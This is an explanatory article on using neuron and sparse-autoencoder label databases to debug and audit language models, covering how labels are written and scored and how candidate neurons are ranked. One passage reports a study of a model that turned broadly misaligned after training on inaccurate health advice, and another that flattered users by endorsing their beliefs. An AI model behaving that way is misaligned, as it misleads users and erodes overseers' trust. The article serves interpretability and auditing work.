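# Using neuron description databases to debug and audit language models

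## Neurons, labels and what an investigator wants from them

A neuron description database lists the units, or neurons, inside a language model, each with a short label for the kind of text that makes it fire. In most databases, another language model wrote the labels. Researchers search them to find out why a model made a particular mistake, to fix that mistake, or to look for problems that nobody has reported yet.

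Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. An investigator can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether the model compared 11 with 8, treated the numbers as something other than decimals, or repeated an error from its training text. In October 2024, the research lab Transluce traced the mistake to neurons labeled as relating to Bible verses and dates, and 9.11 does come after 9.8 as a verse or a date.

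### How a neuron gets its value

Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer updates these numbers by adding its output to them. A layer first runs attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each token separately. The neurons are in the MLPs, with 14,336 in each of the 32 layers and 458,752 in total. Each neuron produces one number per token, called its activation.

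In older models such as GPT-2 that number comes from one comparison. The model multiplies the residual stream entry by entry with a list of learned weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a function that flattens most negative values to about zero. Llama models make two comparisons, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*:

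*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

Here *x* is the rescaled residual stream that enters the MLP, *g* and *u* are the neuron's two weight lists, and the dot is the same multiply-and-add. SiLU(*t*) = *t* / (1 + e^(−*t*)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate, while the second can have either sign. If *g* · *x* is 3 and *u* · *x* is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If *u* · *x* is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7. If *g* · *x* is −5, the activation is close to zero in both cases. The model then multiplies a third weight list, *v*, by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream, which later layers and the final prediction use. An activation of 5.7 therefore pushes the stream along *v*, and an activation of −5.7 pushes it in the opposite direction.

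The sign of an activation is its polarity, and it has no fixed meaning. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both *u* and *v* leaves the neuron's effect unchanged, so a negative activation need not mean the absence of anything. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, the paper behind Transluce's database, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled each neuron's two polarities separately, using different text excerpts for each. One of their neurons has its most positive values on phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra", and its most negative values on Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. Some definitions, including the one in Feldhus and Kopf's (2025) survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as active only when its value is positive. An investigator who applied that rule to Llama would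 miss this neuron's response to places in the Pacific Northwest.

Labels of this kind describe what a neuron responds to but not what effect it has. OpenAI, which published the first large database in 2023, gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences, and its label would be the same in both cases. The label also doesn't show whether the neuron strengthens or weakens the pattern it responds to. Across 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons in the early and middle layers often add more of that pattern, whereas neurons in later layers tend more towards removing it. A late-layer neuron labelled "Bible verses" could in principle make a biblical reading less likely.

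### Why one neuron may answer to several concepts

A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. A short label for such a neuron must either leave something out or be too broad to be much use in a search.

The usual explanation is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) summarises this hypothesis, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, which is a fixed pattern of values across many neurons. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three at 120 degrees to one another. Each neuron then takes part in at least two of the three features. The overlap does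 little harm if the features seldom occur together, and most concepts are absent from most texts.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked in real language models for neurons devoted to one concept and for concepts in superposition, and found clean examples of each. A polysemantic neuron does not always imply superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a research note, describes among other possibilities a network whose features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons. Every neuron would look polysemantic even though the network had enough dimensions for all its features.

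Researchers have recently begun to dispute how common the problem is. In OpenAI's 2023 data, GPT-4 produced short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%. Nick Cammarata, who worked on that project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay of 15 October 2026 that the field had misread the evidence. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to pointed, V-shaped contours. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, is that close to 90% of neuron polarities have one main job and roughly 7% have two, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

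These figures measure different things. The 2023 number counts explanations that passed a statistical threshold, the 2026 numbers rest on a judgement about whether a neuron has a main meaning, and the 90% is for a different model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, thought the work was good but said it was not a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

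Even if Cammarata's estimates held up, much of the difficulty of debugging would remain, because a label can be right about a neuron's main function and still be a poor guide to what the neuron is doing in the prompt where the model failed. Cammarata allows for small offshoots around the main function and for other uses of a neuron at low activation, and a model's mistakes may well arise there. Choi and colleagues mention "bible" neurons that were active on inputs with no biblical content.

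### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many researchers responded to polysemanticity by looking for better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained on the internal activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, typically adds a penalty that keeps most of the numbers at zero for each input. Each learned direction is an SAE feature. One public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 131,072 features at a single layer, where the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

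SAE features are attractive because a feature that doesn't have to share a unit with others is more likely to stand for one concept, which a short label can describe. But an SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and whatever it misses has no label. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, add that one concept may split over several features and that features can themselves be polysemantic. They also dispute that a model's computation is spread over too many neurons to work with. On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form, a set as small as those they obtained from SAE features. The test sentences followed fixed templates, so the result may not hold for less regular behaviour, but it weakens the case for dismissing neurons in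 advance. Choi and colleagues labelled neurons for a more practical reason, which is that obtaining them requires no extra training.

An SAE does not remove the uncertainty in the labels either. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform where anyone can browse labelled features, lists two descriptions for feature 74691 at layer 11 of that public SAE. One language model labelled it "lists and sequences", and another labelled it as responding to the numbers and colons in Bible-style verse references. Someone investigating the decimal error would ignore the first label but follow up the second.

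Whichever unit an investigator chooses, the effect of interest may come from a group of units. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Setting all six to zero gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing every neuron in those layers except the six and four others that are active nearly everywhere gave only 0.053. On prompts where the group was at work, removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the others compensated. Such small groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of test prompts, against 3% for a random baseline. For the remaining prompts,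 the researchers cannot tell whether small groups are absent or their method missed them.

### Debugging and auditing

Debugging starts from a known failure. The investigator has a prompt that the model answers wrongly, can usually find a similar one that it answers correctly, and wants to know which neurons contributed to the error. Labels help to reduce several hundred thousand neurons to a few dozen worth testing. The investigator then switches those neurons off, checks whether the answer changes, and does the same to an equal number of random or unrelated neurons for comparison. Because this decisive test does not rely on labels, a bad label wastes time but need not determine the conclusion.

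An auditor has no failing prompt to start from and searches a model for problems that may or may not exist. These could include a reliance on irrelevant cues or a tendency to deceive, which OpenAI gave as examples of things that are hard to detect from a model's outputs. Auditing therefore depends much more on the labels than debugging does. If a neuron responds to a worrying concept but its label leaves that concept out, the search will miss the neuron, and no later experiment on the neurons it did return will reveal the omission.

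*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to interpret a neuron's label. The observational claim is that the neuron fires on all the texts that concern the concept, and only on those. The causal claim is that the model uses the neuron to carry the concept through to its output. Debugging depends chiefly on the causal claim, which needs to hold only for the prompts in question. An audit also needs the neuron to fire on all the texts that concern the concept, within the range of inputs the audit is meant to cover. In the paper's tests of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect. These were early labels for an old model, but they show that a plausible label can be far from satisfying either claim.

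An auditor who finds a suspected problem can try to confirm it by looking for prompts on which it changes the model's behaviour, and then proceed as in debugging. A clean result is harder to interpret. Nanda's worry about Cammarata's programme applies here: one may understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee of a complete picture, and a neuron that looks harmless alone could contribute to something harmful when it fires together with another. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its technique had a long way to go before it could reveal behaviours like dishonesty.

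### From GPT-2 XL to public libraries

Researchers were describing the neurons of image models in words well before anyone did so for a whole language model. OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) on 9 May 2023 (Willison, 2023). The team had GPT-4 write a label for each neuron of GPT-2 XL, an already old model, and then scored each label by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Just over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. The team also grouped labels with similar meanings, an early form of the search that later tools rely on.

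Transluce published its database for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model, on 23 October 2024. It applied the method to a more recent model and released the database with an interface that let users see which labelled neurons were active in a conversation, search them by meaning and change their values. Users could therefore debug the model with the labels, whereas OpenAI's labels had been mainly a research dataset.

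Work on SAE features was growing at the same time, helped by falling costs. EleutherAI, an open research group, estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model for about $1,300, compared with some $200,000 for earlier methods. Neuronpedia now offers several collections of labeled features, including OpenMOSS's and EleutherAI's sets for Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope, from May 2026. Users can search the labels for a word or enter a text to see which features it activates. Goodfire built a feature interface for Llama 3 but deprecated it and its API in February 2026. The company's recent research has returned to neurons. Shilov and colleagues have put their neuron groups online with a language model's descriptions of what the groups do, and they warn that these descriptions may be inaccurate or too broad.

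An investigator trying to explain a failure first checks how good the database's labels are, because their quality varies between layers and between neurons. The investigator then collects prompts on which the model fails and close variants on which it succeeds, and ranks the neurons by how active they are or by how much they seem to contribute to the wrong token. Searching and grouping the labels of the top-ranked neurons can suggest a hypothesis, for instance that the model is treating decimals as verse numbers. Before acting on it, the investigator checks what those neurons respond to in the collected prompts, since the labels may be based on quite different texts. The investigator then intervenes on the neurons, using a control set for comparison, and considers other reasons why the answer might have changed. If the explanation holds up, the investigator can try a repair and check what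 else it changes. An auditor has to find a failure before explaining it, so an audit starts with a search through the labels or with neurons that are unexpectedly active on ordinary prompts, and then follows the same steps.

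## How a description database is made and what its scores mean

To describe a neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Transluce had one language model, the explainer, read 10 to 20 short texts on which the neuron fired strongly and describe what they had in common. Another language model, the simulator, then tried to predict the neuron's activations from that description alone, and the accuracy of its predictions became the description's score. How far an investigator can trust a description therefore depends on which texts the explainer read and what the simulator had learned before scoring.

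### Collecting the exemplars

Choi and colleagues wanted texts varied enough to bring out many kinds of behaviour in a chat model that had learned mostly from web pages. They combined LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of about a million chatbot conversations, with a 10-billion-token sample of the web-text collection FineWeb, and used excerpts of at most 95 tokens from both. The first 30 tokens of every excerpt are the standard opening of a Llama chat, so the model read the web text as if a user had typed it. They divided the excerpts into three equal parts, one for writing labels, one for choosing between them and one for a final test.

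Each neuron's exemplars are the excerpts in which its activation peaked highest, along with a separate set in which it was most negative.

Short excerpts limit what the labels can cover. If a neuron responds to something established several paragraphs earlier in a conversation, a 95-token excerpt will not include it, and the explainer will have to describe whatever else makes the neuron fire.

### Writing many labels and keeping one

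The explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its prompt showed the exemplars with double braces around the tokens that activated the neuron most strongly. In 2023 OpenAI had instead given its explainer a list of tokens with a number beside each. Choi and colleagues suspected that this format broke up the text too much, and in their tests it produced lower-scoring labels. Asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering also lowered the scores, perhaps because the answers became less varied.

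Variety matters because a single attempt at a label often fails. One of the paper's examples is neuron 8883 in layer 31. Its exemplars include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian sentence about datasets, a bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. These have no topic in common, but each contains the letters "ab" or their Cyrillic equivalent, in words such as "ABLE", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito". The explainer wrote five labels for the neuron's positive activations, given here in shortened form:

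| Candidate label | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Specific delimited terms, often technical | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

Four of the five labels would have misled anyone who searched the database. The label about stability probably comes from treating "stab" as meaningful when it was only a string of letters. The one about "delimited terms" seems to describe the braces that the researchers added.

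The average score of the best label rose with the number of attempts, quickly at first and then more slowly. To get good labels in fewer attempts, the team had GPT-4o-mini write 50 labels for each polarity of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the best label from each set. The original model would have needed about 150 attempts to match the fine-tuned model's results with 50. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 labels for each polarity of every neuron, and the team used the simulator to choose one for the database.

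That makes a total of 917,504 labels. The researchers paid $15,951 for the explainer and $5,174 for the simulator's computing time, or about $0.046 per neuron. They also trained an explainer based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself. It scored slightly higher but was slower on their hardware, so the database uses GPT-4o-mini's labels. Transluce has published the weights of the Llama explainer and the simulator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Investigators can use them to write and score new labels from texts closer to the failure they are studying.

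### The simulation score

The simulator reads a label and an excerpt and predicts, for each token, how strongly the neuron fires on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the real activations:

*r* = Σ(*p* − *p̄*)(*a* − *ā*) / √[Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*a* − *ā*)²]

Here *p* is the prediction for a token, *a* is the real activation, *p̄* and *ā* are their averages, and each sum runs over all the tokens. The score is 1 if predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 if they have no linear relation.

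Suppose a neuron fires mainly on the numbers in Bible references, and the text is "Read John 3:16", which splits into five tokens. The invented figures below show the calculation for two possible labels.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "Bible references" | Predicted from "verse numbers in Bible references" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| John | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
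| : | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 16 | 9 | 7 | 10 |

Each column averages 5. With the label "Bible references", the simulator predicts that the neuron will fire on "John", but it hardly does. Multiplying each prediction's difference from 5 by the real activation's difference from 5 gives 25, −9, 0, 0 and 8, which add up to 24. The squared differences add up to 38 for the predictions and 60 for the activations, so the score is 24 / √(38 × 60), or about 0.50. With "verse numbers in Bible references", the products add up to 65 and the predictions' squared differences to 74, so the score is 65 / √(74 × 60), or about 0.98.

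Halving all the predictions would leave both scores unchanged. A high score therefore means that the label helps to predict where a neuron fires more and where it fires less, but not necessarily the actual values. The square of the score is the share of the variation in the activations that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains. That share is about 74% for a score of 0.86 and about 37% for a score of 0.61.

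In the real procedure, one correlation covers all the tokens in 25 excerpts. Twenty are the excerpts on which the neuron fires most strongly, drawn from text the explainer did not see, and five are random. The random excerpts are included to penalise labels so broad that the simulator would expect activity everywhere.

Choosing the best of 25 labels by their score on these excerpts must inflate the scores somewhat, since some labels will do well by luck. The researchers checked this for 100 neurons using text they had held back for a final test, and the scores differed by only 0.04 on average.

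### The comparison with a human expert

Choi and colleagues also compared the automated labels with labels written by a person. Four people tried writing labels, and the one with consistently higher scores, a co-author of the paper, then labeled 100 randomly chosen neurons. This expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer and could check a label's score and revise it, which took six hours and about three attempts per neuron. On the held-back text, the automated labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55. The automated label scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

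Part of that lead may come from the explainer having 25 attempts at each neuron. The comparison also depends on the score being the right measure of a label. Nobody tested whether readers found the automated labels more useful, or whether those labels led investigators to the right neurons more often.

The researchers had trained their simulator on labels from an explainer much like the one they were testing, which could have given the automated labels an advantage. They scored both sets again with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model that used a written prompt and had no special training for the task. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the expert's. The automated labels still did better, scoring higher for 65 of the 100 neurons, but changing the simulator had lowered both averages by more than 0.2, several times the gap between the automated and expert labels.

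The labels were the same in both tests, so the drop in score must come from the simulators. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on thousands of sets of excerpts, each paired with a label and the real activations of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This training can teach a simulator things that labels rarely mention, such as whether a neuron labelled with a phrase tends to fire on the phrase's first word or its last. The 70B model lacked this training, and it used OpenAI's 2023 prompt, which Choi and colleagues had not tried to improve.

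Some of what the fine-tuned simulator learned could be legitimate, just as an experienced reader gets more out of a terse catalogue entry than a newcomer does. But it could also have learned associations between wording and activations that mean nothing to a person, which the paper lists among its method's limitations. In that case, the selection step would favour labels that are more informative to the simulator than to the people who use the database. Feldhus and Kopf raise the same objection to simulation scores in general, because a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at pattern matching more than the quality of the description.

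Both simulators still scored the automated labels slightly higher than the human ones, and under both, neurons with high-scoring automated labels tended to have high-scoring human labels too. The score is therefore reasonably good for ranking labels when one simulator has done all the scoring, but it is a poor basis for comparing databases. OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL averaged 0.151, but they described a different model, came from different texts and were scored with a different simulator, and nobody has separated these effects from the quality of the labels.

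Averages also obscure considerable variation within Transluce's database. The mean score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, the scores form two clusters, one of well-described neurons and one of poorly described ones, so the layer's mean doesn't reliably indicate how well any particular neuron is described.

### What a high score can miss

The most serious limitation for debugging is that both the labels and the scores rest mainly on the texts where a neuron fires most strongly. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons which contributed heavily to an output often had activations below this top range, so their labels might describe text that has little to do with the output being debugged. The researchers planned to add labels for weaker activations. The texts with the strongest activations remain a common starting point, including in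 *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating language models for labelling polysemantic neurons.

EleutherAI tested how much the choice of examples matters, using SAE features from GPT-2 and Llama. When the explainer was given only the examples that activated a feature most strongly, its labels were too narrow and did worse on the rest of the feature's range. Labels based on examples from the whole range did better at weaker activations. Weak activations were still harder to describe, so sampling more widely only partly solves the problem.

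A label can also be too broad, and the simulation score detects this poorly. EleutherAI's example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentioned only "stop" would still earn a high score, because the top exemplars all contain "stop" in the right context and random texts seldom contain the word. The scoring texts would expose the error only if they included sentences such as "the bus stop is closed". An investigator who changed this feature's value to affect every mention of stopping would be surprised by the result. Transluce's early users had this problem when steering, and Choi and colleagues concluded that scores should give more weight to precision.

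EleutherAI proposed cheaper tests that cover a wider range of activations. In "detection", a language model reads a label and a mixture of whole texts and picks out the texts on which the feature should fire. In "fuzzing", some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether the feature fired on those tokens. At July 2024 prices, scoring a million features with GPT-4o-mini would have cost about $125 by either test and $4,700 by simulation. The average of the two test scores correlated at 0.61 with simulation scores, so the methods broadly agree but would often rank individual labels differently.

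These tests have weaknesses too. In the fuzzing test, the model was very bad at noticing wrongly marked tokens, even though the researchers had chosen those tokens at random. EleutherAI also asked a model to write new sentences to fit each of 300 labels. For a significant fraction of the labels, the sentences did not activate the feature, either because the labels lacked necessary context or because the model was bad at following them.

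None of these scores measures a unit's effect on the model's output. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a family of small research models, that fired on function words and punctuation with no evident pattern, and the explainer could not interpret it from the texts. The explainer revised its label after receiving a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely, which were "her", "she", "herself" and similar words. A person investigating gender bias would want to find this feature, and a label based only on the activating texts would not have helped. Transluce's labels are based only on such texts and have the same gap, as Transluce acknowledges.

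### Databases available in late 2026

Transluce's database is unusual because it covers every neuron of one chat model. Most other public labels are for features, and Neuronpedia has the largest collection of these. The site includes features from both SAEs and transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce what an MLP layer computes from the activations it receives, rather than the activations themselves. Its features therefore represent the layer's computation, while an SAE's features describe the model's state at one point.

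The OpenMOSS features on Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope* page and EleutherAI's features both belong to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has learned to continue text but has not been further trained as a chat assistant. Transluce labelled the chat version, so neither set can be used to check its labels directly. Neuronpedia does have a set of SAEs for the chat version, made by the researcher Andy Arditi at seven layers between 3 and 27, as its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced in November 2025.

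Google DeepMind has produced the broadest coverage of a model family. Its Gemma Scope describes the Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 describes the Gemma 3 models. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Gemma Scope 2 has more than 64 million SAE and transcoder features across ten Gemma 3 models, in both base and chat versions. Some labels were still missing when they wrote in January, and they expected to finish the labels in February.

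Coverage of other families is thinner. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (May 2026) announced features for four Qwen 3 models, three Qwen 3.5 models and one Olmo 3 model, covering a single layer near the middle of each. Neuronpedia's features for Llama 3.3 70B, from a Goodfire SAE, cover only layer 50. An investigator can search such a collection for a concept and find nothing because the model represents the concept in a different layer.

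The site has also brought back neurons. According to a 9 November 2026 post in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, it has 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community. Even if each explanation described a different neuron, only about 15% of the neurons would have one.

The labels come from a mixture of explainers. One widely used method on Neuronpedia is OpenAI's from 2023, which uses a list of tokens and numbers. Choi and colleagues got worse results with that format than with highlighted text. Newer models, including GPT-5 nano, now write labels using OpenAI's method. In November 2025 the site replaced many Gemma Scope labels in certain layers, using a new prompt designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the smallest Gemma 2 model, these were layers 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24. Neighbouring layers may therefore have labels of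 different ages and styles, and a difference between their labels need not reflect a difference in the model. Lin and Chanin acknowledge that the process involves a lot of judgement, and call many of the settings "vibes-based".

There is no such resource for the leading commercial models. In October 2026 Neuronpedia listed about 40 models, all with publicly available weights. OpenAI's entries are GPT-2 Small, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and a small model trained on Python code. Google's are all Gemma models, and Anthropic has none. Labelling requires recording a model's activations on a large body of text, which outsiders cannot do if they can reach the model only through a company's service. The companies could label their own models, but an outside auditor would then depend on them to publish the results.

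Even an open model listed on Neuronpedia may not have labels. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, is on the site's list of models, but none of the site's feature collections is named after it. Neuronpedia also hosts Jacobian lenses, a separate tool for examining a model's internal states, and in July 2026 it had them for 36 models. Larger models may follow. IBTimes UK reports that Goodfire has extracted activations from a trillion-parameter model, though the technical paper to accompany Cammarata's essay had not yet appeared.

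### Checking a database before using it

An investigator should first check that the database describes the exact model that failed. A name like "Llama-3.1-8B" can mean the base or the chat version, and further training can change what a neuron responds to. Neuronpedia's pages usually identify the exact model. One page for Gemma Scope 2, for example, lists the 4-billion-parameter chat model, a transcoder at layer 26 and a width of about 262,000 features. The layer and the type of unit matter as much as the model, since feature 500 of one SAE is unrelated to feature 500 of another.

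The size and origin of the source text also matter. A Neuronpedia page for a Pythia feature lists its examples as coming from 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens. Something as specific as a comparison between two decimals may rarely occur in a sample of that size. The examples can also come from a different dataset than the one used to train the SAE, as they do for this feature.

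Unsuitable text or an unsuitable explainer can make a whole set of labels useless. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report that when Neuronpedia labelled the neurons of OpenAI's Python model, general-purpose explainers produced labels like "snippets of code", which is true of everything that model reads. An explainer written for Python produced more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". The exemplars were also hard to interpret until the team removed comments and other strings that the model had not learned from.

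An investigator needs to know whether a label describes a neuron's positive or negative values. One neuron in the same model has its highest values on the keyword "for" and its most negative values on "sorted", a built-in function. SAE features mostly avoid this problem because their values normally stay at or above zero.

A score is useful only if the reader knows how it was produced, including which simulator and texts were used. Neuronpedia now offers some experimental scores that do not involve predicting activations. In the better-performing versions, another model turns the feature directly into a description, and the score measures how similar that description is to the existing label, so the score could be high even if both are wrong. Many labels have no score. For example, the page for the Pythia feature, labeled "the action of understanding or explaining meanings", shows "No Scores".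 An investigator can still use such a label to find a feature, but should read the texts that activate it before building a hypothesis on the label. Saving a copy of the labels, which Neuronpedia offers for download, is also worthwhile because a later rewrite could change the results of the same search.

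## From a wrong answer to a list of candidate neurons

One wrong answer about 9.11 and 9.8 gives an investigator very little to search with. Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question may get the right answer on the next attempt. Even an error that recurs every time may depend on the wording, the order of the two numbers or the numbers themselves. The investigator therefore starts with a set of similar questions, including some that the model answers correctly, because a neuron that behaves the same way in both cases cannot explain the difference.

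### Building the failure set

The choice of questions determines which explanations the investigator can tell apart. The model might treat the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, as people do with verses and dates, or it might pick the number with more digits. The table shows the answer the model would give under each explanation.

| Question: which is larger? | Correct answer | If the model reads the digits after the point as a whole number | If the model prefers the longer number |
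|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.11 |
| 9.8 or 9.05 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.05 |
| 9.80 or 9.11 | 9.80 | 9.80 | No preference |
| 9.3 or 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 | No preference |

Both habits lead to the answer 9.11 on the original question, but they lead to different answers on "9.8 or 9.05". A model that fails only on the original question is probably comparing 11 with 8. This result doesn't show whether the model treats the numbers as verses, dates or software versions, because 9.11 comes after 9.8 in all three. Asking every question in both orders also shows whether the model tends to choose whichever number comes first.

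Counting right answers over repeated attempts is a coarse measure. The answers "9.8" and "9.11" share their first two tokens, "9" and ".", so when a model begins its reply with the number it picks as larger, the third token, "8" or "11", determines its answer. An investigator can read the model's probabilities for both tokens at that point. A change that lowers the probability of "11" from 90% to 60% has clearly had an effect, even though the most likely answer stays the same.

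Matched pairs make the later comparison cleaner. For their subject–verb test, Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 sentence pairs per task, each with a singular subject in one sentence and a plural subject in the other, and kept 40 pairs for evaluation. Holding some questions back is sensible in any investigation, because neurons picked for standing out on one set of questions will usually stand out less on the next.

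An investigator can also keep the prompt fixed and compare different replies to it. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied an OpenAI model that had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave more widely. They sampled replies to the same prompts until they had 35 pairs, each with one acceptable and one misaligned reply. For another model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, they collected 148 pairs. An investigator could do the same with the decimal question if the model sometimes gets it right.

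When the prompt is fixed, however, comparing activations on it can't identify candidate neurons. A transformer's activations on the prompt don't depend on the text generated afterwards, so they are identical for the good and the bad reply. Only the neurons' estimated effects on the two replies can differ.

### Ranking by activation

The simplest search runs the failing prompt through the model and lists the most active neurons. Raw activations are a poor way to rank neurons because some neurons routinely reach much larger values than others. Transluce's Monitor, the interface built on its label database, divides each activation by an extreme quantile of the same neuron's activations, a value the neuron exceeds on only a tiny share of tokens. If one neuron has an activation of 3.0 and an extreme quantile of 12, and another has an activation of 0.8 and an extreme quantile of 1.0, their normalised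 activations are 0.25 and 0.8, so the second neuron ranks higher despite its smaller raw value. For a negative activation, the divisor comes from the negative end of the neuron's range.

This ranking suits an investigator who wants to know what the model detects in a text and has no particular output token in mind. It also favours neurons whose labels are more likely to apply, because labels describe each neuron's strongest activations and a normalised value near 1 means the neuron's activation on the prompt is in that range.

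A very active neuron may have nothing to do with the error. For example, neurons that respond to digits or to questions will be active on every item in the failure set. Subtracting each neuron's average activation on the correctly answered questions removes many of these, but a neuron's activation can differ between the two groups without affecting the answer.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared activation with attribution, which estimates a unit's effect on the output. They took the top 100 SAE features by each ranking, steered with each feature in turn and had GPT-5 grade the results. In both cases they studied, the attribution list contained more features that could move a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. This isn't a pure test of the two measures, because the activation ranking compared the misbehaving model with a separate, well-behaved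 one, whereas the attribution ranking compared good and bad replies from a single model. Both differences, in the measure and in what was compared, favour a method that looks directly at the bad behaviour.

### Ranking by attribution

For a chosen output token, Monitor calculates a neuron's attribution as

attribution = *e* × ∂*z*/∂*e*

Here *e* is the neuron's activation and *z* is the log-probability of the output token (the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it). The derivative ∂*z*/∂*e* is the rate at which *z* changes for small changes in *e*. The product *e* · ∂*z*/∂*e* estimates how much of *z* is due to the neuron having its present value instead of zero.

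If *e* is 2.0 and the derivative is −0.3, the attribution is −0.6. The neuron is making the token less likely, and setting it to zero should raise *z* by about 0.6. That would multiply the token's probability by about 1.8, for example from 20% to 36%. If the token is the mistaken "11", this neuron is reducing the error, and the candidates are neurons with large positive attributions. A neuron with an activation of −2.0 and the same derivative would be a candidate, because its attribution is +0.6. The relevant label would be the one for that neuron's negative values.

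Attribution is the right search when the failure can be traced to a specific token, as in the decimal case. Ranking by the derivative alone finds neurons that could change the answer if activated, including many that are inactive on the prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make this distinction and recommend computing attribution on the model's own replies, since the aim is to explain what the model did.

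The formula compares the neuron's value with zero. A more general version replaces *e* with the difference between *e* and a baseline. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the average activation over many prompts as the baseline. If the neuron in the example averages 1.5, its attribution shrinks from −0.6 to (2.0 − 1.5) × −0.3, or −0.15, because most of its activity is normal for it. Arora and colleagues used the value on the matched prompt when they had one. If that value is 1.9, the attribution is only −0.03, and the neuron can explain almost none of the difference between the two prompts. They also tested a zero baseline, because nobody knows enough about many behaviours to write matched prompts for them, and reported that their main findings still held.

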